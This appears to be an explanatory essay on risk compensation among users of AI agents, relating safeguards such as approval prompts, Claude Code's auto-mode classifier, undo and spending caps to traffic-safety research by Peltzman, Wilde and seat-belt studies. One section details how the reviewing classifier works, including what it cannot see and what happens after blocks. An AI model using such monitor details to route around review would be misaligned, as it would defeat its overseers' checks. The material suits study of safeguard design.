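# Risk compensation when users trust AI agent safeguards

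## What risk compensation means for someone who delegates work to an AI agent

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risk because they believe they are better protected. A driver with better brakes, for example, may follow the next car more closely. People who delegate work to AI agents could do something similar. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions on a user's behalf, such as editing files, sending messages or paying for things. Companies that sell agents add safeguards, which are features meant to prevent or limit harm from those actions. If users who feel protected then delegate more dangerous work or stop checking the agent's work, they lose some of the safeguards' benefit.

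Suppose a developer uses Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, on a program she maintains. At first she gives it small jobs, such as fixing a bug in one function or adding a missing test, and reads each change before accepting it. Then she learns that she can undo its edits. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a checkpoint of her code before each instruction she types, and a rewind command restores the code, the conversation or both. She now asks the agent to restructure the whole payments module, lets it edit without asking her, and goes to lunch, reasoning that she can rewind if the result is bad. She is mostly right, but the agent may also run commands whose effects rewinding cannot undo.

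That decision combined all three ways users can respond to a safeguard. She delegated a riskier task, since more can break in a payments module than in a single function. She granted a broader permission by letting the agent edit without asking. She also supervised less, since nobody read anything until she came back. Other people will make only one of these changes. A cautious bookkeeper might let an agent pay invoices for the first time because a spending cap limits the damage, but still read every invoice.

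### What the safeguards do

An approval prompt stops the agent before an action so that the user can allow or refuse it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. The prompt protects users only if they read it and sometimes refuse. Users can also switch to auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time, either for one kind of action, such as edits inside the project folder, or for nearly everything. Auto-approve is tempting because, with prompts on, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

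Automatic review replaces the person who approves an agent's actions with a second model. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would start in this mode from 14 August 2026; newer versions of the program start in it on every plan. The reviewing model, a classifier, allows or blocks an action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two passes. A fast yes-or-no filter leans towards blocking, and a slower pass then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's prose, which could persuade it to allow an action, or the results of tool calls, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. File reads and ordinary edits inside the project skip the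 classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Undo leaves the agent free to act and lets the user restore an earlier state, provided she notices the problem while that state is still saved. Claude Code, for example, keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. Agents that book and pay need a different kind of undo. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) discusses a database engineering technique that pairs each step of a job with a compensating action, such as releasing a held budget or cancelling a pending charge, which runs automatically if a later step fails.

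Spending caps limit how much an agent can spend, but they don't check whether a purchase is sensible. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, documentation from a company that safeguards digital assets, lists a per-purchase limit, a budget, a list of approved vendors and an approval step for large amounts. The agent never holds the keys to the money and has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, so the limits hold even if the agent ignores them. Circle, a payments company, offers caps per transaction, day, week and month on an agent's wallet.

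These products are partly meant to reduce supervision. Anthropic presents auto mode as a way to leave a model running for hours on large tasks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues more generally that an agent becomes more useful in practice as people inspect it less, and that the work of checking then moves into the system around the agent. We therefore can't conclude much from the fact that users watch less after a safeguard is added, and it is more useful to measure how much harm remains once they have adjusted.

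### Counting what users give back

A simple product keeps the parts of the problem separate:

Expected harm = tasks delegated × chance of a harmful action per task × share the user misses × share the safeguard misses × loss per harm

The first two terms make up exposure, which is the number of tasks the user delegates and the danger of each. The third reflects supervision, the user's own checking of the agent's actions before, during or after they happen. Riskier tasks raise the chance of a harmful action and often the loss. Broader permissions do the same, because an agent with access to more systems can damage more of them. Less supervision raises the share of harmful actions the user misses.

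Different safeguards lower different factors in the product. Automatic review lowers the share of harms the safeguard misses, and so does undo, if a harm that the user fully reverses counts as one the safeguard stopped. A spending cap mainly lowers the loss per harm. Approval prompts can lower the share the user misses, but only if the user pays attention to them.

Any numerical estimate of the combined risk has to use the safeguard's miss rate for the harmful actions that the user also misses. A tired person and a classifier may overlook the same subtle mistake, and multiplying two separately measured miss rates would then make the pair look safer than it is. The estimate also has to separate the user's behaviour from the product's design. Automatic review usually replaces approval prompts, and a user who sees no prompts checks less, whatever she believes about her safety. That loss of checking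 should count as an effect of the design, and only her own choices, such as whether she still reads the finished changes, should count as her behaviour.

This gives three definitions. The engineering effect is the fall in harm that a safeguard would bring if users behaved exactly as before. The behavioural response is the change in what users delegate, permit or check that the safeguard causes. The offset is the share of the engineering effect that the behavioural response cancels:

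Offset = (actual harm − harm expected with unchanged behaviour) ÷ (harm before − harm expected with unchanged behaviour)

An offset of 0% means that users kept all of the safeguard's protection, and 100% means that they lost all of it through riskier behaviour. Above 100%, harm is higher than it was without the safeguard. When risk compensation cancels part or all of a safety measure's benefit, economists call the loss the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who studied car-safety rules in the 1970s. Some writers treat the two terms as synonyms, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) does, but it helps to distinguish the behaviour (risk compensation) from its result (the Peltzman effect).

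All the numbers in this example are invented. A group of users delegates 100 tasks to an agent, which attempts something harmful in 2% of them. The users miss 70% of those attempts, and each resulting harm counts as one unit of loss. The users then get a safeguard that stops 80% of the harmful attempts they miss.

| | Before | Safeguard, same behaviour | Safeguard, changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
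| Tasks delegated | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of a harmful action per task | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Share the user misses | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Share the safeguard misses | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Loss per harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 1.40 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Based on the engineering alone, harm should have fallen by 80%, but it fell by 42%. Users' riskier behavior offset 0.53 units of the expected 1.12-unit reduction, or about 47%.

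Each of the users' three changes looks modest. Delegating more tasks would have produced an offset of 12.5% on its own, delegating more dangerous tasks another 12.5%, and checking less closely about 7%. These add up to 32%, but the total offset is larger because the changes multiply. The extra tasks are also more dangerous, and the users watch all of them less closely. Someone who measured only one of these changes would underestimate the offset.

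The size of the offset also depends on whether harm is counted in total or per task. The users in the example got 150 tasks done instead of 100, and their harm per task fell by 61%. Counted per task, the offset is only about 23%. The definition above uses total harm because that is what people suffer, but it doesn't account for the value of the extra 50 tasks.

Researchers in traffic safety and energy have long used the same calculation. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change that engineers would expect if road users did not react. His f is the offset with the sign reversed, so f in the example is about −0.47. Evans also allowed for values above zero, where people become more careful and the measure works better than its designers expected. An agent safeguard could in principle have this effect, for instance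 if a blocked action reminded the user what the agent could break. Energy researchers call their equivalent the rebound effect. *The Rebound Effect* (2007), a review from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), notes that real savings from efficient technology generally fall short of engineering estimates, and gives greater use of heating or travel as one explanation. CREDS, a British research centre on energy demand, reports that researchers usually state the rebound as a percentage of the expected savings.

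### The break-even point

A safeguard that stops a share *e* of the harm reaching it lets through 1 − *e*. If users then take enough extra risk to multiply the incoming harm by 1/(1 − *e*), they end up with as much harm as before. When *e* is 80%, that factor is five. In the example, the incoming harm grew from 1.40 to 4.05, a factor of about 2.9, so the users still suffered much less harm than before.

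Under this rule, a small increase in incoming harm can cancel the benefit of a weak safeguard. The next table keeps the users' response the same as in the example, at 2.9 times as much incoming harm, and changes only the quality of the safeguard.

| Share the safeguard stops | Growth that would cancel it | Harm after the response (1.40 before) | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.03 | 189% |
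| 80% | 5-fold | 0.81 | 47% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 0.41 | 21% |
| 95% | 20-fold | 0.20 | 10% |

The same user behaviour causes a minor loss in the bottom row and a backfire in the top row. For this behaviour, the crossover is at a safeguard that stops about 65%. The offset therefore depends on the safeguard as well as on users, so a percentage measured for one safeguard can't be applied to another of different strength.

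The worst combination is a weak safeguard that users believe is strong, because people adjust their behavior to the protection they think they have, while the break-even point depends on their actual protection. The coverage gap is the difference between what users think a safeguard protects and what it does protect. A user who believed that undo would reverse 95% of accidents could reasonably triple her exposure. If it reversed only half of them, tripling her exposure would leave her worse off than having no undo at all and keeping her exposure unchanged.

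There is also a limit to how much harm inattention alone can add, and it is higher for users who were more careful to begin with. If a user who already misses 70% of harmful actions starts missing all of them, incoming harm grows by a factor of 1.43, far less than the fivefold growth that would cancel an 80% safeguard. If a careful user who misses only 10% stops checking, incoming harm grows tenfold, and the same safeguard leaves her with twice the harm she had before.

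Exposure has no such limit. Suppose the more dangerous tasks in the example also do twice as much harm when they go wrong. Expected harm then rises to 1.62 and the offset reaches about 120%, so expected harm is higher than it would be without the safeguard, even though the safeguard stops four harms in five. A spending cap prevents this increase in exposure for payments, unless the user raises the cap.

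### Other reasons to watch less

Risk compensation is one explanation for an observed offset. Evans disliked using the phrase to name the offset itself because it implies a cause that may not have been shown. With agents, there are at least three other possible explanations.

- Habituation means paying less attention to a prompt because one has seen it many times, and it can wear down a user who feels no safer than on the first day.
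- Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone or something else bears the loss, so it turns on who pays, whereas risk compensation can occur when the user pays for everything herself.
- Justified trust in a better agent means checking less because the agent now attempts fewer harmful actions, and in that case the fall in supervision answers a real fall in danger and would have happened without any safeguard.

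Bhatia and Neuman treat moral hazard and risk compensation as two names for the same effect, and they worry mainly about the people who build agents. They argue that if recovering from mistakes is easy, agent developers will be tempted to let the agent guess more often, because they benefit from interrupting users less while someone else has to deal with the constant rollbacks. This is moral hazard in the strict sense, and Bhatia and Neuman offer it as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in production. The developer who went to lunch is in a different position, because she has to stay late to fix the payments module if it is broken when she gets back.

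## The case that users trade safety for more risk

The developer who went to lunch wanted the payments module finished and was willing to accept some risk. She had kept the agent on small jobs because its mistakes were hard to fix. Undo made them easier to fix, so she handed over more. In the strongest form of this view, she was not careless. People give up a little safety every day for speed, convenience or finished work. A safeguard lets them have more of those things at the same risk, so it would be strange if they used the whole improvement to be safer.

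Most of the evidence comes from driving. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an economics textbook, repeats a thought experiment by the economist Armen Alchian in which every steering wheel has a spear pointing at the driver's heart. Tailgating would presumably become rare. If a deadlier car makes people drive more carefully, a safer car should make them drive a bit less carefully. This argument establishes the direction of the effect but not its size, which is the main point of dispute.

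### Peltzman's drivers

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices, but the studies assumed that people would drive the new cars as they had driven the old ones.

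Sam Peltzman dropped that assumption in a 1975 article, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. He described the typical driver as trading off the probability of dying against "driving intensity" (speed, thrills and the like), much as a worker trades off income against leisure. Because a safer car makes death less likely at any given driving intensity, Peltzman expected drivers to give up some of the added safety to drive more intensively.

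LibreTexts models the idea with a driver whose accident risk is *r* and whose car has safety *S*. The driver gets intensity equal to *S* × *r*, so a safer car yields more intensity for each unit of risk. Drivers like intensity and dislike accidents, so satisfaction is (1 − *r*) × intensity. This equals *S* × *r* × (1 − *r*), which is highest when *r* is one half, whatever the value of *S*. If the car becomes twice as safe, an engineer who assumes that intensity stays fixed expects the risk to fall from 50% to 25%. The driver instead doubles her intensity and stays at 50%, an offset of 100%. The textbook uses absurdly high risks only to make the graphs easier to read. The complete offset depends on the preferences that the textbook gives its driver, and a driver with other preferences would keep some of the safety. We can't determine from theory alone which kind of driver is more common.

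Peltzman therefore had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He fitted equations that related the death rate to economic conditions and other factors, used them to predict the death rate without regulation, and compared the prediction with what happened. The result he was most confident of, as quoted by the Fraser Institute, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

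His figures for pedestrians matter as much as that total, because they test whether drivers changed their behaviour. In the national data over time, the rules seemed to have saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. A padded dashboard does not protect someone on foot, so if people had driven as before, pedestrian deaths should have stayed the same. The rise suggests that they drove differently. Peltzman's evidence supports this explanation only partly, because the pattern did not appear in his cross-section data, which compare different places.

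His conclusion that the offsets were "virtually complete" also counts the safety that people would have bought without any law, which is not risk compensation. If many buyers were already choosing cars with seat belts, a law requiring them achieves less than engineers calculate, even if nobody drives any worse. Peltzman (2007), in *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations*, describes two separate ways in which regulation loses its effect. People change their behaviour against its purpose, and ordinary progress would have delivered much of the benefit anyway, only more slowly. In the terms used for agents here, only the first is a behavioural response, while the second reduces the engineering effect that we can credit to the rule.

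By the break-even rule, drivers could cancel a safeguard that stops one death in six by multiplying the incoming danger by only 1.2, or by less if they would have bought some of the devices anyway. If agent users reacted just as strongly and brought 20% more potential harm to a safeguard that stops 80% of it, they would lose only 5% of its benefit. Even if Peltzman's result is right, it doesn't show that people will multiply their exposure several times over when the protection is strong.

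### The dispute over his numbers

Peltzman's method depends on predicting what would have happened without the rules, and critics challenged that prediction almost immediately. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains both a critique and a reply. H. C. Joksch rebuilt the equations for deaths over time and found them unstable, which in his view made them useless for prediction. He also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, left out important ones, and used some that were correlated with each other.

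The last objection arises because a national series supplies one death rate per year, and many possible explanations for it, such as incomes or the number of young drivers, can change together over a couple of decades. An equation may then fit the past well without separating their influences, and once that pattern changes, small differences in the choice of variables can produce quite different forecasts. Here the whole engineering effect was a 20% difference in deaths, so a forecast error of that size could create the appearance of a complete offset or hide a real one.

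Joksch also reported that the comparisons between places disagreed with the comparisons over time on important factors, and that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers didn't match their actual accident rates. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Leon Robertson disputed the pedestrian argument. He objected to Peltzman's grouping of different kinds of deaths and his use of proxy measures. When Robertson changed the model to allow for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the proxies he thought misleading, the results supported the opposite conclusion, that regulation had reduced deaths.

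In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) later replaced national totals with records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and accounted for each vehicle's type, its age and the rules that applied to it. He estimated that the federal standards prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Vehicles built to the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's argument implies they should have had more. Buyers of newer cars may differ from people who drive old ones, and controlling for a vehicle's age only partly deals with that. But comparing vehicles on the same roads in the same years depends much less on a forecast of the national trend.

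Economists who re-examined the question in the 1980s mostly argued against a complete offset. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model considerably altered its result, and they estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, gave the risk-compensation view the most support of the three. They detected some offsetting behaviour in data over time but concluded that the engineering effects appeared to be much larger. John Graham worked on two of these studies, so the three aren't fully independent.

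Peltzman sometimes made weaker claims than his most quoted sentence. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a monograph from the end of the same year, describes the evidence as only "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". In a 2016 interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the original study "a primitive piece of work" and said that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He answers his critics that they accept the theory of an offsetting response and dispute only its size in particular cases. That describes Crandall and Graham fairly, but it is a large concession, because the size of the response was the surprising part of the 1975 article.

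### Wilde's constant risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in 1982. In his theory of risk homeostasis, drivers have a target level of risk per unit of time and adjust their behaviour to return to it. Under this theory, if engineers straighten a road, people drive faster on it until each hour of driving is about as dangerous as before. Only a change in the target would permanently reduce the danger of an hour's driving.

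Wilde's theory goes further than Peltzman's in two ways. First, Wilde held that drivers cancel the benefit of every safety device, whereas Peltzman thought the size of the offset depends on what drivers want and what the device does, so it could be 10% for one device and 100% for another. Second, Wilde held that drivers return to a particular amount of risk, while Peltzman's drivers dislike risk and accept it to get somewhere faster. Leonard Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, found Wilde's second claim hard to believe. He argued that the risk of crashing attracts drivers about as much as the risk of disease attracts people to sex, and that people drive fast because speed is pleasant.

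The theory also predicts that people will take more care when their surroundings become more dangerous, and some evidence fits. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, planners expected accidents to rise for a while. Instead, traffic deaths fell substantially in both countries. Drivers evidently responded to the danger, but more strongly than the theory predicts, because if they had kept their risk constant, there would have been as many deaths as before. The theory can explain the fall only if drivers at first thought the new arrangement was more dangerous than it was. That's plausible, but the theory is then about perceived risk, and actual deaths no longer test it directly.

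Actual risk varies too much for the strict version to hold. Evans reports that deaths per mile on one class of US rural road were more than nine times as high as on urban Interstates, and that the national rate in 1921 was more than ten times the rate in 1988. Wilde's target is a risk per hour, so differences in speed could explain part of these gaps, since people who travel twice as fast at the same risk per hour have half the risk per mile. But they can't account for a factor of nine or ten. Danger also rises sharply at every junction within a single trip, and drivers can do little to even it out.

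If strict homeostasis held for agents, no improvement in a safeguard would help for long, because users would hand over riskier work until they suffered as much harm each week as before. The road evidence gives no reason to expect users to offset improvements so exactly. But people may adjust until they *feel* about as safe as before. If so, when agent users say in a survey that they feel no less safe than last year, we learn almost nothing about how much harm they are suffering.

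### What drivers do with better equipment

National death rates are only indirect evidence of how individual drivers behave. Studies of particular drivers using particular equipment give better evidence for the view that users trade safety for more risk, and the best known is a trial with Munich taxis.

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer during hard braking and usually stops in a shorter distance. A German researcher predicted from earlier crash records that fitting them to every car in the country could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* describes how Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm then tested drivers' responses by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with and without the brakes. Random assignment matters because riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy the brakes, which could explain why German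 insurers had found that cars with them crashed more often than similar cars without them. In the taxi trial, the drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and the total didn't change. They seemed to take less care on snow and ice than the brakes justified.

The offset was therefore roughly complete for the number of crashes but smaller for harm, because the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented. Evans concluded that the brakes still reduced harm, but by less than engineers had expected. There are other reasons to treat the result with caution. A 10% benefit is easy to miss in the crash record of one taxi fleet. Taxi drivers earn more when they finish trips sooner and spend all day learning what a car can do, so they may respond more strongly to better brakes than other drivers would. Some of the extra crashes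 may not reflect bolder driving, since a car that stops in a shorter distance is more likely to be hit from behind by one that can't.

An experiment that Evans ran with Robert Herman in 1976 measured how much of an added safety margin drivers give up. A driver waited in a stationary car at a crossing on a private road while another car approached at constant speed, and the researchers recorded the last moment at which the driver was still willing to cross. They set the waiting car to accelerate either normally or sluggishly. Normal acceleration gave drivers an extra half second of safety margin, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it, or 74%, by accepting tighter gaps. The same people drove under both conditions after practising, so differences between bold and timid drivers cannot explain the result. But people who know they are in an experiment on a private road may behave differently in traffic,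 and a smaller margin does not necessarily lead to an accident.

Rumar and colleagues found a similar effect when they observed Swedish drivers in ordinary traffic without the drivers' knowledge. Cars with studded tyres took a bend faster than cars without them, but the extra speed used up only part of the additional grip.

In one study, people with more apparent protection ended up worse off. Herms (1972), which Evans also describes, compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Cars hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but even after Herms adjusted for that, about twice as many people were hit per user. Evans's explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel more secure without making drivers more careful. However, the painted crossings do not seem to have been chosen at random,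 and the people who seek them out may be more likely to walk slowly.

The most one-sided evidence comes from stock-car racing. NASCAR, the main American series, required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Pope and Tollison (2010), as quoted by the Fraser Institute, reported that the rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but raised the number of accidents per race. Sobel and Nesbit had already argued in 2007 that racing drivers respond to safer cars by driving more recklessly. A neck restraint can't prevent a collision, so if collisions become more frequent once drivers wear it, and nothing else has changed, the drivers must be taking more risk.

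Racing series often alter their cars, tracks and rules, so a comparison of races before and after a mandate usually picks up other changes too. The result also supports a large offset less strongly than it first appears to. The restraint was meant to prevent serious injuries and prevented nearly all of them, so the offset in driver injuries must have been small, however many more cars were wrecked. The bolder driving instead led to a kind of harm that the restraint didn't cover. By analogy, users who can restore their own files could become careless about messages that an agent sends to other people, but this is a guess.

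Racing drivers also gain more than most drivers from a little extra speed. Drivers in the Indianapolis 500 have died at about 1,400 times the rate per mile of ordinary American drivers, and Evans doubted that one theory of risk could hold across such a range. A good model should explain why racing drivers give up so much more of their added safety by taking risks than commuters do.

### When the offset should be large

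In 2024, the economist Philip Trammell offered an explanation for how AI laboratories decide how capable a system to release. He noted that the same form could describe anyone who deploys something with some chance of a bad outcome. The version below applies it to a person using an agent.

The user chooses an amount of delegation, *C*, which covers both how much she hands over and how dangerous it is. The safeguard has quality *S*. The chance that no accident happens is

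e^(−C/S)

so it is 100% when she delegates nothing, falls as she delegates more, and rises with the quality of the safeguard. If there is no accident, she gets a payoff of *C* + *k*. If there is one, she gets nothing. The constant *k* is therefore the payoff from delegating nothing at all, measured against the outcome of an accident. It is positive for most people, who would rather do the work themselves than have the agent wreck it. Her expected payoff is

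(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

A small increase in *C* raises the first factor by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the second by a proportion of 1/*S*. She should go on delegating more as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and stop where they are equal:

1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k

If *S* is no larger than *k*, she delegates nothing. Otherwise, putting her choice back into the first formula gives the safety she ends up with:

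e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(−1 + k/S)

When *k* is zero, her chance of avoiding an accident is e^(−1), or 37%, for every value of *S*. Better safeguards then have no effect on safety, just as safer cars had no effect on the textbook driver. When *k* is positive, a better safeguard leaves her less safe. With *k* = 1, raising *S* from 2 to 4 makes her increase *C* from 1 to 3. The safeguard halves the danger of each unit of delegation, but she triples the number of units, so her chance of avoiding an accident falls from 61% to 47%. Had she kept *C* at 1, it would have risen to 78%. Her extra delegation therefore offsets 178% of the reduction in accident risk that the safeguard would otherwise have produced.

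She isn't making a mistake. Before the improvement, she was holding back work that she wanted to hand over, and the safeguard made handing it over worthwhile. Trammell's comparison is with early aircraft. If airliners still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash in total. (The result reverses if *k* is negative, as it might be for a company that will fail unless it automates. Such a company already takes enormous risks, and a better safeguard makes it safer.)

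So far we have assumed that the user can always find more to delegate. Real users run out, because they have only so much work or because the remaining tasks aren't worth giving to an agent. Suppose instead that *C* can't exceed 3.

| Safeguard quality *S* | Chosen *C*, no limit | Chance of no accident | Chosen *C*, limit of 3 | Chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
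| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |

With the limit, safety first falls and then recovers as *S* rises. Up to *S* = 4, she uses every improvement to delegate more. After that she has nothing left to delegate, so the offset on any further improvement is zero and she gets its full safety benefit. The estimated offset therefore depends on when it is measured. It is 178% between *S* = 2 and *S* = 4, but 45% from 2 to 12. Aviation seems to have gone through both stages. Safer planes first made air travel possible, which led to more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer because passengers gain little from riskier flying.

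This also explains the racing drivers' behavior. In a race, going slightly faster noticeably improves the chance of winning, so drivers can always use extra protection to go faster. Most commuters would save only a few minutes by speeding up. For this reason, Trammell expected larger offsets in racing than in ordinary driving, and larger ones in driving than in flying.

The model assumes that the user knows how good her safeguard is, and false confidence would make her much less safe. If she believes *S* is twice its true value, she chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*, and her chance of avoiding an accident is e^(−2 + k/S). With *k* = 1, a true *S* of 4 and no limit on delegation, that chance is 17%, compared with 47% for a correctly informed user.

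The model's assumptions make large offsets more likely. It assumes that in an accident the user loses everything, including the value of all the work that went well. That is reasonable for a laboratory worried about a catastrophe, and perhaps for a company whose agent could delete its only copy of a database, but not for someone who delegates a hundred separate errands and loses one, because she keeps the other ninety-nine. The safety formula also implies that when *S* doubles, she can delegate twice as much at the same risk. But some safeguards protect modest tasks far better than ambitious ones, which gives users a reason to stay with modest tasks. Trammell recommended looking for safety work of that kind, and he thought that offsets are usually partial in practice.

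Users also take time to respond to a safeguard. They have to notice that they are better protected and then think of riskier work to hand over, and until they do, their behavior offsets none of the safeguard's benefit. Measurements from the first weeks after a launch would therefore tend to show a small offset even if a large one developed later.

In practice, applying the model means estimating how much work people still hold back because they are afraid of what the agent might do. If a small company has months of database changes it doesn't yet dare to give an agent, a better safeguard could plausibly lead to more accidents. The bookkeeper whose agent already pays every invoice has nothing more to hand over, so she would keep nearly all of the added protection as long as she went on reading the invoices.

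## The case that safeguards keep most of their benefit

People who think safeguards keep most of their benefit believe most users resemble the bookkeeper, who has little left to hand over. They accept that feeling safer makes some people bolder, but doubt that many have enough risky work waiting to cancel out the benefit of a strong safeguard.

This view also rests on better data than Peltzman had. States adopted seat-belt laws at different times between 1984 and the mid-1990s, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet, instead of relying on a national forecast.

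### What seat-belt laws did to death rates

Seat belts make a good test of risk compensation because engineers know roughly how well they protect people in a crash. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) cites laboratory evidence that belts can prevent 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. Belts don't protect pedestrians, so researchers could use deaths outside cars to test for careless driving, as Peltzman had.

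The effect of seat belts on deaths is hard to measure because danger also affects belt use. People buckle up more often where the roads are dangerous, so the states with the most belt use can have the most deaths even if belts save lives. Cohen and Einav collected belt-use figures, mostly from roadside observers, for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, and estimated the effect of belts in several ways. The table gives the change in deaths per billion miles driven if everyone in a state went from never wearing a belt to always wearing one.

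| What the comparison uses | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between states as well as changes over time | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Only changes within each state | −2.7 | −0.1 |
| Only changes within each state that its belt law explains | −5.2 | +0.7 |

When Cohen and Einav compared each state only with itself, more belt use went with fewer deaths inside cars. In the top row, more belt use goes with more deaths both inside and outside cars. Taken alone, that pattern looks like strong evidence for risk compensation, and Cohen and Einav think it misled some earlier researchers into concluding that belts encourage careless driving.

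The bottom row addresses a remaining problem, which is that a state where deaths are rising may campaign for seat belts, again making belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that belt laws could explain. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if the police could stop drivers just for breaking it, and by about 11 if they needed another reason to stop them. This method would mislead if states had passed their laws because deaths were rising. Cohen and Einav found no sign of that, and they argue that the timing depended mostly on what else the legislatures had to deal with.

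The study concluded that seat belts save lives and have no statistically significant effect on people outside cars, which doesn't establish that there is no effect. The best estimate is 0.7 extra deaths outside cars, which would cancel about 13% of the 5.2 deaths avoided inside them. The margin of error runs from a small additional saving to a loss of about 40% of the benefit. The figure of 5.2 already accounts for deaths inside cars caused by bolder driving. The study is strong evidence against a complete offset, but a moderate one could have gone undetected.

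In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 8% after the belt law in states that let the police stop drivers just for being unbelted, which is consistent with risk compensation. Cohen and Einav could not explain the rise, but they doubt that belts caused it, because it disappeared when they changed the form of the equation and because deaths outside cars did not rise with belt use itself.

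The laws also saved fewer lives than the government had hoped. The federal road-safety agency estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav's estimate is 1,500 to 3,000. They attribute the difference to the agency's method, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, a rate that differs from the one observed on the road. If an engineering forecast is too high, treating the whole shortfall as a behavioural response overestimates how much of the benefit that response offset.

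The economist William Evans (not Leonard Evans, who wrote about the Munich taxis) and Graham had studied the same laws in 1991, using deaths in all 50 states from 1975 to 1987. They also compared each state with itself and allowed for unemployment and miles driven. Deaths among car occupants fell by about 8%, roughly as engineers had predicted. But in states with the weaker kind of enforcement, deaths rose by about 3% among motorcyclists, 9% among pedestrians and 14% among cyclists. Evans and Graham called this evidence weak and the offset small compared with the lives saved. They also warned that drivers might need several more years to finish adjusting.

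Later data suggest this did not happen on a large scale. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws with stronger enforcement reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%, and the reduction lasted four or more years after a law took effect. If drivers had gradually offset the protection by taking more risks, the reduction should have shrunk. In the main results, deaths outside cars did not change significantly.

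Those results come from weighting every state equally, so Wyoming has as much influence as California. In an appendix, Anderson and colleagues weighted the states by population instead. In three of four versions of that analysis, they found more deaths among people outside cars after states moved from weaker to stronger enforcement. This is the best evidence in their paper that some drivers responded by driving less carefully.

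Even so, risk compensation would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. During the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and about 5,000 outside them. A 5 to 9% fall in deaths inside cars would save 1,750 to 3,150 lives a year. Deaths outside cars would have to rise by 35 to 63% to offset that, and none of these studies found a rise close to that size. *Risk compensation or risk reduction?* (2007), another study of state seat belt laws, found that people outside cars became safer too.

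### Watching people before and after

Death rates are only indirect evidence of how people drive, so some researchers observed drivers directly. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, observed driving in Newfoundland before and after a law that raised belt use from 16% of drivers to 77%. They found no sign that people drove more riskily. A similarly titled report, *Mandatory belt use and driver risk taking*, describes a before-and-after study that checked drivers' speed, the gap they left to the car in front, the gaps they accepted when turning, and what they did at yellow lights, and found that none of these became riskier. In a second study, drivers took sharp bends more slowly eight or nine months after a belt law than they had a year earlier.

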